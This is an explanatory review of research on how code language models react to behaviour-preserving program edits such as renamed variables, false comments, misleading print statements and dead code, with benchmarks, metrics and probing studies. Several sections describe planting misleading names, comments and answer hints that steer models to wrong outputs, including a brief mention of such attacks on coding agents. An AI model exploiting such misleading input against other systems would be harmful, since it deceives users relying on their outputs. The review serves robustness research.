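# How code models react to program changes that leave behaviour the same

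## Programs that behave the same but read differently

A code model is a language model that works on programs. It may complete, repair or describe them, or predict what they will return. It receives a program as text, and programs with different text can behave the same. For example, a programmer can rename a variable, delete a comment or swap one kind of loop for another without changing what the program does. Researchers call such an edit a semantics-preserving transformation, where "semantics" means what a program does when it runs. To test a model, they ask it the same question about the original program and an edited version, then compare the answers. A model's robustness is the degree to which its correct answers stay correct after such edits.

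The test is appealing partly because it needs no answer key. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025), a review of 45 such studies, explains the idea with the sine function. A tester who does not know the sine of some number can still check that sin(x) equals sin(π − x), and software that gives different values for the two must be wrong somewhere. Likewise, if a model labels one version of a program as open to attack and an equivalent version as safe, one of the labels is wrong, even if nobody knows which.

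### One function in six versions

This Python function counts the even numbers in a list:

```python
def count_even(numbers):
    count = 0
    for number in numbers:
        if number % 2 == 0:
            count += 1
    return count
```

For the list [1, 2, 4], the function returns 2. The expression `number % 2` is the remainder after division by 2, which is 0 for 2 and 4, so the function counts those two numbers.

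Names that a programmer chose, such as `count_even` and `number`, are identifiers. Here is the function with placeholder names, which describe nothing:

```python
def f(var1):
    var2 = 0
    for var3 in var1:
        if var3 % 2 == 0:
            var2 += 1
    return var2
```

Python runs this exactly as before. A person has lost the hint in the name and has to trace the loop.

A misleading name is worse than a meaningless one. Suppose only the first line of the original changes, to `def sum_odd(numbers):`. Given [1, 2, 4], the function still returns 2, but a model that relies on the name will answer 1, the sum of the odd numbers. That answer also shows that the name caused the error.

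A false comment works in much the same way. Python ignores whatever follows a `#`, so the comment below has no effect on the result, but anyone who believes it will expect 4:

```python
def count_even(numbers):
    # Return the largest number in the list.
    count = 0
    for number in numbers:
        if number % 2 == 0:
            count += 1
    return count
```

Dead code is code that never runs, or that runs without affecting the result. The condition in this version is never true, so the count never becomes 100:

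```python
def count_even(numbers):
    count = 0
    for number in numbers:
        if number % 2 == 0:
            count += 1
    if False:
        count = 100
    return count
```

Finally, the `for` loop can become a `while` loop that steps through the list by position:

```python
def count_even(numbers):
    count = 0
    i = 0
    while i < len(numbers):
        if numbers[i] % 2 == 0:
            count += 1
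        i += 1
    return count
```

### What counts as the same behaviour

*A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that repair whole code repositories, gives a strict definition of programs that behave the same. On every possible input, the original and the edited program must return the same value or raise the same exception (Python's term for an error that interrupts the program). They must also have the same effects on the outside world, such as printed text or saved files, and if one halts, the other must too. The two programs may differ in speed and memory use.

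The `while` version above does not behave the same as the original on every possible input. Given the set {1, 2, 4}, the original function returns 2, but the `while` version stops with an error because sets are unordered and Python cannot fetch their elements by position. The rewrite is safe only where the function always receives lists. Mahmud and colleagues avoid the problem by rewriting `for` loops with `iter` and `next`, the built-in functions that fetch elements one at a time from any collection. They leave a loop alone if the surrounding code has given either name another meaning.

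Renaming looks like the safest edit of all, and in a short function that nothing else uses, it is. In a larger program it can go wrong in several ways:

- Python lets a caller name the argument it passes, as in `count_even(numbers=[1, 2, 4])`. This call fails once the parameter is `var1`.
- Another file may import `count_even` by name. If the name is gone, the import fails.
- A program can inspect itself, which programmers call reflection. Python's `locals()` returns the names and values of a function's local variables, so code that prints the result will now print `var2` where it used to print `count`. An added variable that nothing else uses would show up there too.

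Mahmud and colleagues rename only certain local variables, never parameters, functions or imported names, and skip any edit they cannot show is safe.

Other researchers use a looser standard. *CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) inserts misleading messages as both comments and print statements. A print statement doesn't affect the return value but adds to the printed output, so by the strict definition it changes the program's behaviour. This doesn't matter if the model is asked only about the return value.

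### Checking by running tests

No general procedure can decide, for any two programs, whether they behave identically, which is a basic result of computability theory. Researchers can, however, run both versions and compare the results. Mahmud and colleagues tried 14 kinds of edit on three open-source Python projects, each with roughly 10,000 to 20,000 tests. They applied one kind at a time, everywhere it fitted, and reran all the tests. No test changed its outcome. They add that this is "not a proof of equivalence", since the programs could still behave differently on inputs the tests don't cover. For example, the `while` version of `count_even` would pass a test suite that used only lists.

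Lam and colleagues run each edited program only on the inputs that come with the benchmark. Whether those runs are enough depends on what the model is asked. If it is asked what the function returns on [1, 2, 4], one run on that input gives the right answer, even if the two versions differ on other inputs. If it is asked for a summary or a repair, one run does little to establish the right answer.

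Older results call for some caution, because some of the "failures" in this literature may be models responding correctly to a program whose behaviour had changed. In *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025) took 39 published transformations for C and C++ from four research projects and checked up to 20 edited functions for each by hand. For 23 of the 39, they found at least one function whose behaviour had changed. A single bad case was enough to disqualify a transformation, so this does not mean that most of the edited programs were broken.

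### The families of change

Asgari and colleagues list 121 different transformations. Most of them fall into a few families, which the running example can illustrate:

| Family | Edit to `count_even` |
|---|---|
| Names | `count_even` becomes `f` or `sum_odd` |
| Comments | a false comment appears above the loop |
| Unused code | an `if False:` block appears before the last line |
| Order | `number % 2 == 0` becomes `0 == number % 2` |
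| Control flow | the `for` loop becomes a `while` loop |
| Layout | blank lines appear, or tabs replace spaces |

Researchers have studied some of these changes more than others. Of the papers in the review, 86.5% rename identifiers, 64.5% insert dead code and 58% rewrite control flow, while fewer than one in ten change comments. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) distinguish four kinds of renaming: replacing names with placeholders, with strings of characters that are hard to tell apart, with words from an unrelated field such as medicine, or with misleading names.

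Swapping the two sides of a `+` in Python can change what a program does. The order doesn't matter for numbers, but `+` also joins strings, and `"ab" + "c"` is a different string from `"c" + "ab"`.

Le and colleagues offer a useful way to think about the families. They describe code as carrying meaning through two channels: its structure, which determines what the machine does, and its names and any comments, which programmers use to tell each other what the code is for. In their example, the model GPT-4o was given a program that implements the game Minesweeper. With the original names, it identified the game and described its rules. When the names were obscured, it described updates to a grid line by line and did not mention a game.

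How to interpret a model's failure depends on how the change affected the information in the program. Placeholder names such as `var2` remove information that a reader could reasonably have used, while a misleading name or a false comment adds information that is wrong. Turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop preserves everything a reader could have learned from the original. A failure after the loop change is therefore harder to excuse than one after names are replaced with placeholders, because no information was lost.

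### The tasks

Output prediction, in which a model states what a function returns on a given input without running it, is the cleanest task for this purpose. *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard benchmark, which has 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, each with one input and its output. A language model wrote the functions, and the researchers kept only those that a good programmer could work through in about a minute. The model under test replaces the `??` in a line such as `assert f([1, 2, 4]) == ??`, and Python checks the completed line. CRUXEval also has the reverse task, finding an input that produces a given output. All its functions are already named `f`, so a renaming test can remove little more information.

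*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) draws on programming contests, where people wrote the solutions and the functions usually have descriptive names. Its tasks include predicting a program's output (called "code execution"), writing a program from a description, and repairing a faulty program after seeing the test it failed.

Output prediction is no longer hard for the best models if they can write out intermediate steps first. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026) used programs considerably longer than CRUXEval's. With reasoning set to high, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol predicted the final output correctly for 93.0% of the shorter runs and 77.0% of the longer ones. With reasoning at its minimum, it was correct for 46.2% of the shorter runs. A robustness result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the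 model's reasoning setting.

Four other tasks come up often:

- In summarisation, a model describes in words what a piece of code is for.
- In completion, it receives part of a function and writes the rest. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ReCode*, supply the first half of a known solution, edit that half, and run tests on whatever the model adds.
- In repair, it fixes a fault, either in one function or somewhere in a whole repository.
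- In vulnerability detection, it labels a function as open to attack or not. Hort and colleagues use a collection of 27,318 C and C++ functions with such labels.

How much of a model's answer should stay the same depends on the task. A predicted output or a vulnerability label should be identical for both versions of the program. A completion may use different variable names as long as it passes the same tests. Summaries are harder to judge because names convey part of a program's purpose, so a summary of the Minesweeper code may reasonably be less informative when the names are removed.

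### Three measures that can disagree

Suppose a model answers questions about 100 programs and then about one edited version of each:

| | Edited version right | Edited version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 71 | 9 |
| Original wrong | 7 | 13 |

The accuracy drop is the fall in the percentage of right answers. The model got 80 originals right (71 + 9) and 78 edited versions right (71 + 7), so accuracy fell by 2 percentage points. The share of changed answers is 16%, because 9 programs switched from right to wrong and 7 switched from wrong to right. The share of programs right on every variant, including the original, is 71%.

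With N programs, of which B were right at first, L went from right to wrong and G went from wrong to right, the three are:

- accuracy drop = (L − G) / N
- share of changed answers = (L + G) / N
- share right on every variant = (B − L) / N, when there is one edited version

Losses and gains cancel in the first formula but add up in the second, so accuracy can stay steady even when many individual results change. The third measure can only stay level or fall as researchers add variants, so reports should give the number of variants alongside it. ReCode's worst-case scores build on this measure, and adversarial attacks go further by searching for a variant that makes the model fail.

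*On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models* (2020) also counts an answer as changed when a model switches from one wrong answer to another. In the table above, these cases fall in the cell containing 13.

Aditi (2026), in *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations*, asked models to write formal statements of how a circuit should behave, given its code in a hardware design language. When neutral names replaced the originals, 21 of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's 295 answers went from right to wrong and 18 went from wrong to right. Accuracy fell by only 1.0 point, but 13.2% of the results changed. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite's accuracy rose from 53.9% to 63.7% with the same renaming, although 31 of its 159 right answers became wrong. The sample of 40 programs was too small to establish that renaming helped.

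Hort and colleagues found a more extreme case in two older vulnerability detectors. Edits that passed their manual check changed 49% of the labels, 25% from vulnerable to safe and 24% from safe to vulnerable, so the total number of functions flagged barely changed.

An answer can also change for reasons other than the edit. Most models choose their words partly at random, so a model that gets a certain program right nine times in ten will switch between right and wrong 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) if asked the identical question twice, which is more than the 16% in the example. Aditi deals with this by turning the random choice off. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, instead estimate the noise and subtract it. They added long strings of meaningless words to general exam questions. They also asked each unaltered question 20 times, calculated from the answers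 how much change would appear by chance alone, and subtracted that from the change they observed. Some change remained. On one set of questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's overall accuracy shifted by only 0.2 points, but its success rate on a single question moved by 4.8 points on average, and fell by 15.9 points in the worst-affected tenth.

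## Variable and function names

Many models change their answer about what a function returns when it is renamed, for example from `count_even` to `f`, so they aren't working out the result from its operations alone. How much accuracy they lose depends on the new name and the task.

### From synonyms to misleading names

Researchers have tried replacements that range from near-synonyms to outright falsehoods:

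| New names | `count_even(numbers)` becomes | What a loss of accuracy would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | `tally_evens(values)` | The model depends on the exact wording, perhaps because it has seen the program before |
| Placeholders | `f(var1)` | The model was using the description in the names |
| Visually confusable names | `lI1l(l1Il)` | The model also has trouble telling the names apart |
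| Terms from another field | `adrenaline(glucagon)` | Irrelevant meanings distract the model |
| Misleading names | `sum_odd(numbers)` | The model trusts the name over the code |

Experiments often don't show the expected increase in harm from each row to the next. One reason is that variables with similar-looking names are easy to mix up, which would trouble even a reader who ignored what the names mean.

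Some variants fall between these rows. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) drew replacement names at random from popular Python projects, so each name was familiar but probably out of place. With these names, GPT-5.2 lost more than 20 points on CRUXEval, while Gemini 3 Pro lost less than one.

### Placeholders and the function name

CodeCrash tests output prediction on 1,279 problems. Lam and colleagues took all 800 from CRUXEval and 479 from LiveCodeBench, which rest on 85 solutions that people submitted to the programming-practice site LeetCode. They first removed the comments and standardised the layout of every program, so that the baseline and the edited version would differ only in the edit. Then they applied seven changes:

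- Four are structural: placeholder names, needlessly complicated conditions, unused code, and all three together.
- Three are textual: false comments, false print statements, and comments that hint at a plausible but wrong answer.

The 17 models all date from 2024 and include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. In the main experiment, they answered directly, without writing out intermediate steps.

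In the renaming test, a function such as `minimumCost(s)` became `f(Var_1)`. The question changed to match, from `minimumCost(s='0011') == ??` to `f(Var_1='0011') == ??`, and the correct answer was still 2.

Placeholders lowered the models' scores by an average of 8.2 points on LiveCodeBench but only 2.4 on CRUXEval. CRUXEval's functions were already named `f`, so renaming removed only parameter and variable names. On LiveCodeBench it also removed function names like `minimumCost`, which describe the function's purpose. The two drops should have been similar if placeholders lowered scores only because they looked odd. Lam and colleagues conclude that the models were relying on the function names.

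That is probably right, but the two benchmarks differ in other ways. LiveCodeBench's programs are more complex, and they solve publicly known problems, so a function name might help a model recall a solution without helping it follow the code. A better test would change one kind of name at a time in code from a single source. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) did roughly this for summarisation, replacing one randomly chosen name in each program. Summary quality fell most when that name was the function's, even though a function name appeared an average of 1.1 times per program, compared with 3.3 times for a parameter name.

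In CodeCrash, the effect of replacing names with placeholders also varied widely between models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 each lost more than 16 points on LiveCodeBench, while Llama 3.1 70B lost 1.4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash 0.4. The three that lost most also had the highest scores with the original names. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 73.8% with the original names and Llama 3.1 70B scored 44.9%. With placeholders they scored 57.1% and 43.5%, so about half of Claude's lead had depended on names.

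### Summaries and step-by-step predictions

*When Names Disappear*, the source of the Minesweeper example, compares summarisation, which needs names, with a task that shouldn't need them. For summarisation, Le and colleagues used LiveCodeBench and ClassEval, a collection of Python classes (bundles of related functions and data) with descriptive names. GPT-4o graded each summary against a reference, on a scale up to 100.

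After renaming, GPT-4o's score for its descriptions of whole ClassEval classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7. DeepSeek V3's score fell the least, from 87.7 to 76.7. On LiveCodeBench, no model lost more than 5.6 points, and Llama 4 Maverick gained slightly. Its contest programs often implement a recognisable algorithm. For example, one program turns a string into a palindrome by comparing characters from both ends, and models described it correctly whatever its variables were called.

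An accurate line-by-line summary still loses marks here if it misses what the program is for, so a low score does not necessarily mean that the summary is wrong. These results mostly measure how much of a program's purpose its names convey.

Output prediction is different, because the code determines the answer whatever the names are. For this task Le and colleagues kept only complex programs, 37 from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench, and told the models to write out a chain of thought, meaning intermediate steps, before answering. Averaged over the four models, the percentages of right answers were:

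| Benchmark | Original | Placeholders | Confusable | Another field | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClassEval | 85.1 | 81.4 | 75.8 | 83.3 | 81.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 90.4 | 83.5 | 76.3 | 81.1 | 87.2 |

Confusable names did the most harm on both benchmarks. Misleading names did surprisingly little, and on LiveCodeBench they were less harmful than placeholders. A plausible explanation is that a model tracing a program step by step has to distinguish the variables but seldom needs the meanings of their names. Misleading names are still ordinary, distinct words, so they are easy to tell apart. The experiment didn't test this explanation. Small differences in the ClassEval row mean little, because the benchmark has only 37 programs and each one changes the score by 2.7 points.

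Le and colleagues suspected that familiar names also help models recall answers from their training data. They tested this by giving the programs new inputs with different correct outputs and counting how often models still gave the old outputs. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o gave the old output 13 times with the original names, 5 times with confusable names and twice with misleading ones. For Llama 4 Maverick, the counts were 9, 5 and 3. Such recall can't be the only reason that changing names lowers accuracy, because DeepSeek V3 never gave an old output on LiveCodeBench, yet its accuracy there fell from 99.3% to 91.8% with confusable names.

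They also released ClassEval-Obf, a version of ClassEval with all four kinds of renaming, as a fairer measure of whether models can follow execution. Renaming keeps models from using the original names to recall a remembered answer, but scores depend on which renaming the tester picks. DeepSeek V3 lost 20.7 points on ClassEval with confusable names and 0.2 with names from another field. Confusable names also make the code harder to read than ordinary code.

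### Names borrowed from another program

Shen and colleagues built Face/Off, a framework that tests how a model's answers change when the names in a program are misleading. It renames only names defined inside the code sample and checks that nothing else in the program's structure has changed. It has three main conditions. The first uses names with similar meanings, which a small language model helps to select. The second uses placeholders such as `func0` and `var0`. The third uses names from a different, randomly chosen program, called the donor.

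The tasks include deciding whether a description fits a piece of code, summarising code, and completing a function from its first few lines. GPT-4o-mini's results are typical of the larger models:

| Task and score | Original | Similar names | Placeholders | Donor's names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, % right | 88.3 | 84.7 | 79.7 | 67.9 |
| Completion, % passing tests | 88.2 | 76.4 | 83.9 | 73.2 |
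| Summarisation, word overlap with a reference | 17.8 | 15.3 | 14.4 | 13.7 |

Guessing would score 50% on the matching task, so 67.9% is only 17.9 points above chance. Almost all the errors were rejections of correct descriptions. GPT-4o-mini accepted 76.5% of correct descriptions when the code had its original names, but 39.2% when it had the donor's names.

A fourth task was code search, in which a model ranks programs by how well they fit a query. The score is 100 if the right program always comes first and 50 if it always comes second. OpenAI's Text-embedding-3 scored 91.5 with the original names, 72.2 with placeholders and 47.2 with donor names.

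In code completion, similar names did more harm than placeholders for all four models, the reverse of the usual order. Shen and colleagues suggest that a near-synonym can introduce associations that a placeholder doesn't have. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 improved from 86.2% to 89.4% with placeholders but dropped to 57.5% with donor names.

The summarisation scores need more caution, because they count words shared with a reference description. In a side experiment, Shen and colleagues randomly shuffled all of a program's tokens (the words and symbols the model reads). GPT-3.5-turbo's summaries of the shuffled code scored 15.0, about the same as its summaries of intact programs with placeholder names. A model can evidently earn much of the score by recognising the topic from a few words.

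#### Do the answers follow the false names?

Shen and colleagues showed each model a program with two descriptions, one of the program and one of the donor, and asked which fitted. With placeholders, three of the four models scored around 99%, the same as before or almost the same. With donor names, those three fell to between 73% and 79%, so they chose the donor's description about a quarter of the time. The fourth, GPT-3.5-turbo, fell to 52.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

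Donor names shifted summaries in the same direction, but less far. The summaries resembled the donor's description more than a random unrelated one, but were still closest to the correct description. In a single completion example, chosen as an illustration, the original function computed the average distance of some numbers from their mean. Given names from a function called `even_odd_count`, GPT-3.5-turbo continued with code that counted even and odd numbers, even though the averaging was already in the code it was given.

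#### When the code makes the answer obvious

Shen and colleagues point out that names can be legitimately useful in all these tasks, so they added a control in which nearby code is enough to determine the answer. The model outputs the type of a variable, such as integer or list. After `total = 0`, for example, the variable is an integer whatever its name. The researchers used 317 variables from 217 projects and changed only each variable's name, either to a placeholder or to a name that suggested a different type.

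Accuracy differed from the original by −3.2 to +2.2 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. GPT-4o-mini scored higher with false names (84.9%) than with placeholders (79.5%).

In CodeCrash, placeholders lowered accuracy even though the code determines the answer, so the control doesn't show that names are irrelevant in every task of this kind. The results may differ because a type is often visible in a single line, while predicting an output means following many steps. The control was also easy because it had only 15 possible types and left all the other names in the program unchanged.

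#### How current the results are

Shen and colleagues published their study in September 2026, but every model in it dates from 2024 or earlier. The larger models were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 and 3.1 70B, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2. Some of the smaller ones, such as CodeBERT, are several years older. Prompt warnings and retraining on renamed code reduced the gaps in these models but did not eliminate them.

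*CTE-Bench* (2026) found a smaller effect than earlier work. Models had to predict how small software services would behave after a change to their code or state, and renaming lowered accuracy on the affected steps by 2.7 points. Predictions for the original and renamed versions agreed as often as predictions from two runs on the renamed version, so much of the variation in individual answers was run-to-run noise.

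### Losing a clue and following a false one

Because a misleading name also removes the true one, a drop in accuracy with misleading names mixes two effects: the lost clue and the false one. They can be separated if the same programs appear in all three versions:

- effect of the lost clue = accuracy with original names − accuracy with placeholders
- effect of the false clue = accuracy with placeholders − accuracy with misleading names

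For GPT-4o-mini's completions in Face/Off, losing informative names accounts for 4.3 points and adding misleading ones accounts for 10.6. CodeCrash's renaming test has no misleading names, so it measures only the effect of losing informative ones.

Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, made the same comparison for output prediction, using 20 short functions in Python and JavaScript. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model (one that learned in training to write long chains of thought), got 63.8% right with the original names, 64.2% with meaningless ones and 51.8% with misleading ones. SmolLM3-3B got 45.0%, 44.0% and 34.2%. For these two models, meaningless names barely changed accuracy, while misleading names lowered it by 10 to 12 points. Most of the DeepSeek model's drop was in JavaScript, where its accuracy fell from 58% to 38%, compared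 with a fall from 70% to 65% in Python. With ten functions per language, that difference could easily come from the particular functions.

These results seem to conflict with *When Names Disappear*, where misleading names only slightly reduced accuracy at output prediction. The models there were far larger, and larger models may be better at following the code itself instead of the names. But the two studies also used different programs and different false names, so model size is only one possible explanation.

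*NameTrap* (2026) uses a similar control for attacks on coding agents, and names chosen to mislead the agents worked much better than neutral or random ones.

Another way to separate the effects is to check whether the wrong answers are the ones the false names imply, such as 1 for `sum_odd`. Face/Off does this with its choice between two descriptions.

In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) tested how models predict a function's output when its wording conflicts with its code. They wrote 45 short Python functions whose names and comments matched the code, then made two conflicting versions of each. One version changed a word, such as "even" to "odd", and the other changed the code, such as a 0 to a 1. Four models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), predicted the outputs directly.

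Accuracy fell by 39.7 points on average when the words contradicted the code. Up to 49% of a model's answers to the conflicting versions matched what the false words implied, which is good evidence that the words influenced the answers. The size of the effect is less informative, because Abdelsalam and colleagues kept only pairs that had misled at least one of the models, and some of the false clues were in comments, not names.

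### Evidence from inside models

All of these experiments use a model's answers to infer what information it relies on. Researchers can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes the code. A common tool is the probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property of the code from the activations alone.

In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) used probes to look for eleven variable roles taken from research on how people understand programs. A "stepper" moves through values that are predictable from the start, while a "gatherer" accumulates the effect of the data. In the `while` version of `count_even`, both `i += 1` and `count += 1` add one, so recognising an addition is not enough to tell the roles apart. The variable `i` is a stepper, but `count` is a gatherer because it grows only when a number is even.

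The test used 4,238 pairs of variables from real code in four languages, each made up of a variable with a given role and a similar one without it. For all five models and all eleven roles, probes on the models' activations did better than classifiers that saw only the variable's name or only the text of the code. The probes' average score was 0.90, where guessing would score 0.50. Replacing the variable's name with a neutral one lowered a related measure of how well the probes ranked the variables by only 0.6 to 1.7 points. The models' information about a variable's role therefore doesn't come mainly from its own name, though other names and comments were still in the code and could have helped.

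A probe can show that information is easy to read from the activations, but not that the model uses it to produce its answer. The probe may also be detecting something that only correlates with the property. Vasson and colleagues tested for this by editing programs so that a variable no longer had its role. The probes ranked the original above the edited version in 81% to 88% of pairs, so they were sensitive to the change. But in yes-or-no classification, they still labelled the role as present in 68% to 71% of the edited programs.

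To test whether models use such information, Vasson and colleagues altered activations associated with particular roles while the models wrote code. The roles in the resulting programs often changed, but the programs often broke too. Role changes in programs that still passed their tests were not clearly more common than with random alterations.

Earlier studies, which Vasson and colleagues review, also found information about programs inside models:

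- Hernández López and colleagues (2022) recovered the full grammatical structure of code with probes.
- Jin and Rinard (2024) recovered intermediate states of a program's execution, in models trained on an artificial language.
- North and colleagues (2025) studied attention heads, the components that pass information between positions in the text, and found that the same heads carry information about variable types in three programming languages.
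- Lucchetti and Guha (2025) restored a model's disrupted type predictions by adjusting its activations, which suggests that a model can have the means to answer correctly and still fail.

The most direct evidence on false names comes from activation patching. Abdelsalam and colleagues ran a model on two versions of a function that differed in one small detail, such as whether the name contained "even" or "odd". They copied the activations at one position and one layer (a stage of the model's processing) from one run into the other, and checked whether the model's preferred answer shifted. If it shifts, the copied activations affect the answer rather than just correlating with it.

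The effect was strongest at the changed word in the early layers and at the final position, just before the answer, in the late layers. In between, it passed through a few other positions. In one example, where "odd" replaced "even", one of these was the `0` in the code's test for even numbers, so the false word had changed how the model represented an unaltered part of the code. Patching locates the information that affects the answer but doesn't show what the model computes with it. Much larger models with long chains of thought may not work the same way.

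## Comments, docstrings and printed messages

Python ignores comments, but adding false ones in CodeCrash lowered the 17 models' scores by an average of 13.5 points over the two benchmarks, compared with 4.6 points for replacing names with placeholders. Comments are also harder to interpret than names, because when a comment and the code disagree, the code may be wrong, and the comment may be the only record of what the programmer wanted.

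### Generic falsehoods and specific hints

To make false comments, Lam and colleagues had GPT-4o write messages that would fit almost any program. They then selected by hand 20 messages for each common type of statement, such as loops, conditions and assignments. In `count_even`, comments of this kind would look like this:

```python
def count_even(numbers):
    count = 0  # 'count' is left over from debugging.
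    # This loop checks the values but changes nothing.
    for number in numbers:
        if number % 2 == 0:
            count += 1  # This step has no effect.
    return count  # The function always returns 0.
```

Print statements can contain the same sort of false message, as in `print('The function always returns 0.')`. A simple tool can delete every comment before the code reaches a model, but print statements are part of the program, so they are harder to filter out.

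A false hint is a comment that states a specific wrong answer. To create one, Lam and colleagues gave GPT-4o a program with its correct answer and asked for a plausible wrong answer. They then added the wrong answer to the program as a single comment, such as `# The return value is 3` where the function returns 2.

### Losses in direct answering

These are the average losses in output prediction, in percentage points, when the models answered directly:

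| Added text | CRUXEval | LiveCodeBench | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| False comments | 12.0 | 16.0 | 13.5 |
| False print statements | 12.3 | 15.0 | 13.3 |
| One false hint | 7.1 | 17.8 | 11.1 |

On LiveCodeBench, one wrong hint lowered performance slightly more than generic false comments throughout the program. Lam and colleagues suggest that models rely on hints most when a program is too complex for them to work out, which would explain the smaller loss on CRUXEval's short functions.

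Individual models varied widely around the averages. On LiveCodeBench, Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 34.2 points with false comments and 12.9 with a false hint. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern, losing 7.1 points with comments and 32.1 with a hint. A model that loses little with one kind of false text may therefore lose much more with another. The ranking of comments and print statements was more stable, with the same format doing more damage on both benchmarks for 14 of the 17 models.

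Lam and colleagues also varied the number of false comments in CRUXEval programs, raising the chance of inserting one at each possible place from 0 to 100% in steps of 10. The Qwen models they tested became less accurate as more false comments were added, and accuracy fell faster in the smaller models. The extra clutter may have caused some of the drop, and CodeCrash has no version with true comments of the same length to separate its effect from that of the false content. The hints are better evidence that content matters, since each is one short comment and adds little clutter.

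Two examples show how false text can override a correct analysis. In both, the model wrote out its steps before answering. The first function builds a Python dictionary from its input. GPT-4o worked out the right contents, then concluded that the step adding them had no effect, as a false comment claimed. Its written steps never mentioned the comments, so a reader couldn't have seen where the error came from. In the second example, Qwen2.5-72B worked out the right counts but answered with an empty list, giving a printed message as its reason.

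### Telling a model to ignore comments

An obvious remedy is to tell the model that comments don't count. Lam and colleagues added an instruction to ignore the comments and any other "non-code elements", and tried it with three models on LiveCodeBench. The figures are percentages of right answers:

| Model and mode | Original | False comments | False comments, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
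| DeepSeek-V3, direct | 67.8 | 39.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4o, direct | 64.5 | 45.7 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, direct | 54.9 | 48.0 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3, chain of thought | 92.1 | 70.2 | 82.1 |
| GPT-4o, chain of thought | 94.4 | 87.5 | 89.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, chain of thought | 90.4 | 85.4 | 86.0 |

The instruction barely helped when models answered directly. When they used chain of thought, it recovered a little over half of the loss for DeepSeek-V3, about a quarter for GPT-4o and about an eighth for Qwen2.5-72B. When models answered directly and were given false hints, the instruction changed scores by less than 0.6 points in either direction.

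One possible reason is that a comment also affects how a model represents the surrounding code. In activation-patching experiments by Abdelsalam and colleagues, a false word changed a model's representation of unedited code. An instruction to ignore the word may come too late to undo this change, but a model that writes out its steps has a chance to return to the code. Lam and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

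Asking a model to look for errors at least helps it notice them. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation*, gave 15 models programming tasks with faulty descriptions. Some descriptions contained false text modelled on CodeCrash's, and others lacked necessary information. The models reported 12% to 57% of the faults without prompting, and 46% to 81% when told to check for errors. OpenAI's o4-mini went from 12% to 71%, so it could detect most of the faults it had failed to report.

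### When false comments raise scores

In input prediction, CRUXEval's reverse task, generic false comments raised direct-answer accuracy by an average of 2.2 points, and false print statements raised it by 0.3. False hints, which named a specific wrong input, lowered it by 12.6 points.

One of GPT-4o's answers shows how a false comment can help. The function takes a text and a list of rules: `@` reverses the text, `~` puts it in capitals, and any other character may delete the last letter. The task was to make the function return `HI~`. Without comments, GPT-4o proposed the text `hi~` with the rules `~@`, which is wrong because the second rule reverses the text to `~IH`. With false comments claiming that most of the operations had no effect, it looked for rules that would leave the text unchanged. This approach works because, for instance, the function returns the text `HI~` as it is when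 there are no rules.

The comments were false, but they pointed towards an easy solution. Output prediction has one right answer, so a model usually has to account for every step that affects it. Input prediction often accepts many answers, including some that skip most of the program. A high score on input prediction is therefore weaker evidence that a model can follow code, and a gain after adding false comments doesn't mean the comments improved the model's understanding.

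### Comments that are right about buggy code

So far the code has defined the correct answer. In repair it doesn't, because the code is what needs to change. Suppose a programmer makes a mistake in the counting function:

```python
def f(numbers):
    # Count the even numbers.
    count = 0
    for number in numbers:
        if number % 2 == 1:
            count += 1
    return count
```

Given [1, 2, 4], this function returns 1, the number of odd values. The comment describes this behaviour incorrectly, so a model that relies on it to predict the output will wrongly answer 2. In a repair task, however, the comment is the only sign of a bug, because without it the function would be a correct way to count odd numbers.

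In *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing*, Vitale, Scalabrino and colleagues (2026) measured how much comments help models fix bugs. They collected Java methods (functions belonging to a class) from before and after real bug fixes, and reserved 11,637 pairs for testing. Developers had commented only about a fifth of the methods, often poorly, so the researchers removed those comments and had GPT-3.5 write new ones. GPT-3.5 read the fixed version of each method and wrote one sentence each on what the method does, why it exists, how it works, how to use it and what properties it guarantees. The researchers then placed these sentences above the buggy version, like a docstring (the description at the head of a function).

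They trained two small models to repair code, both with and without comments in the training examples. The scores are the percentages of repairs that exactly matched the developer's own:

| Model and training | Tested without comments | Tested with comments |
|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+, trained without comments | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| CodeT5+, trained with comments | 2.8 | 9.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, trained without comments | 5.6 | 7.9 |
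| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, trained with comments | 5.1 | 12.8 |

GPT-4.1, a much larger model that received no special training, rose from 6.1% to 8.6%. All the scores are low partly because exact-match scoring excludes valid repairs that differ from the developer's.

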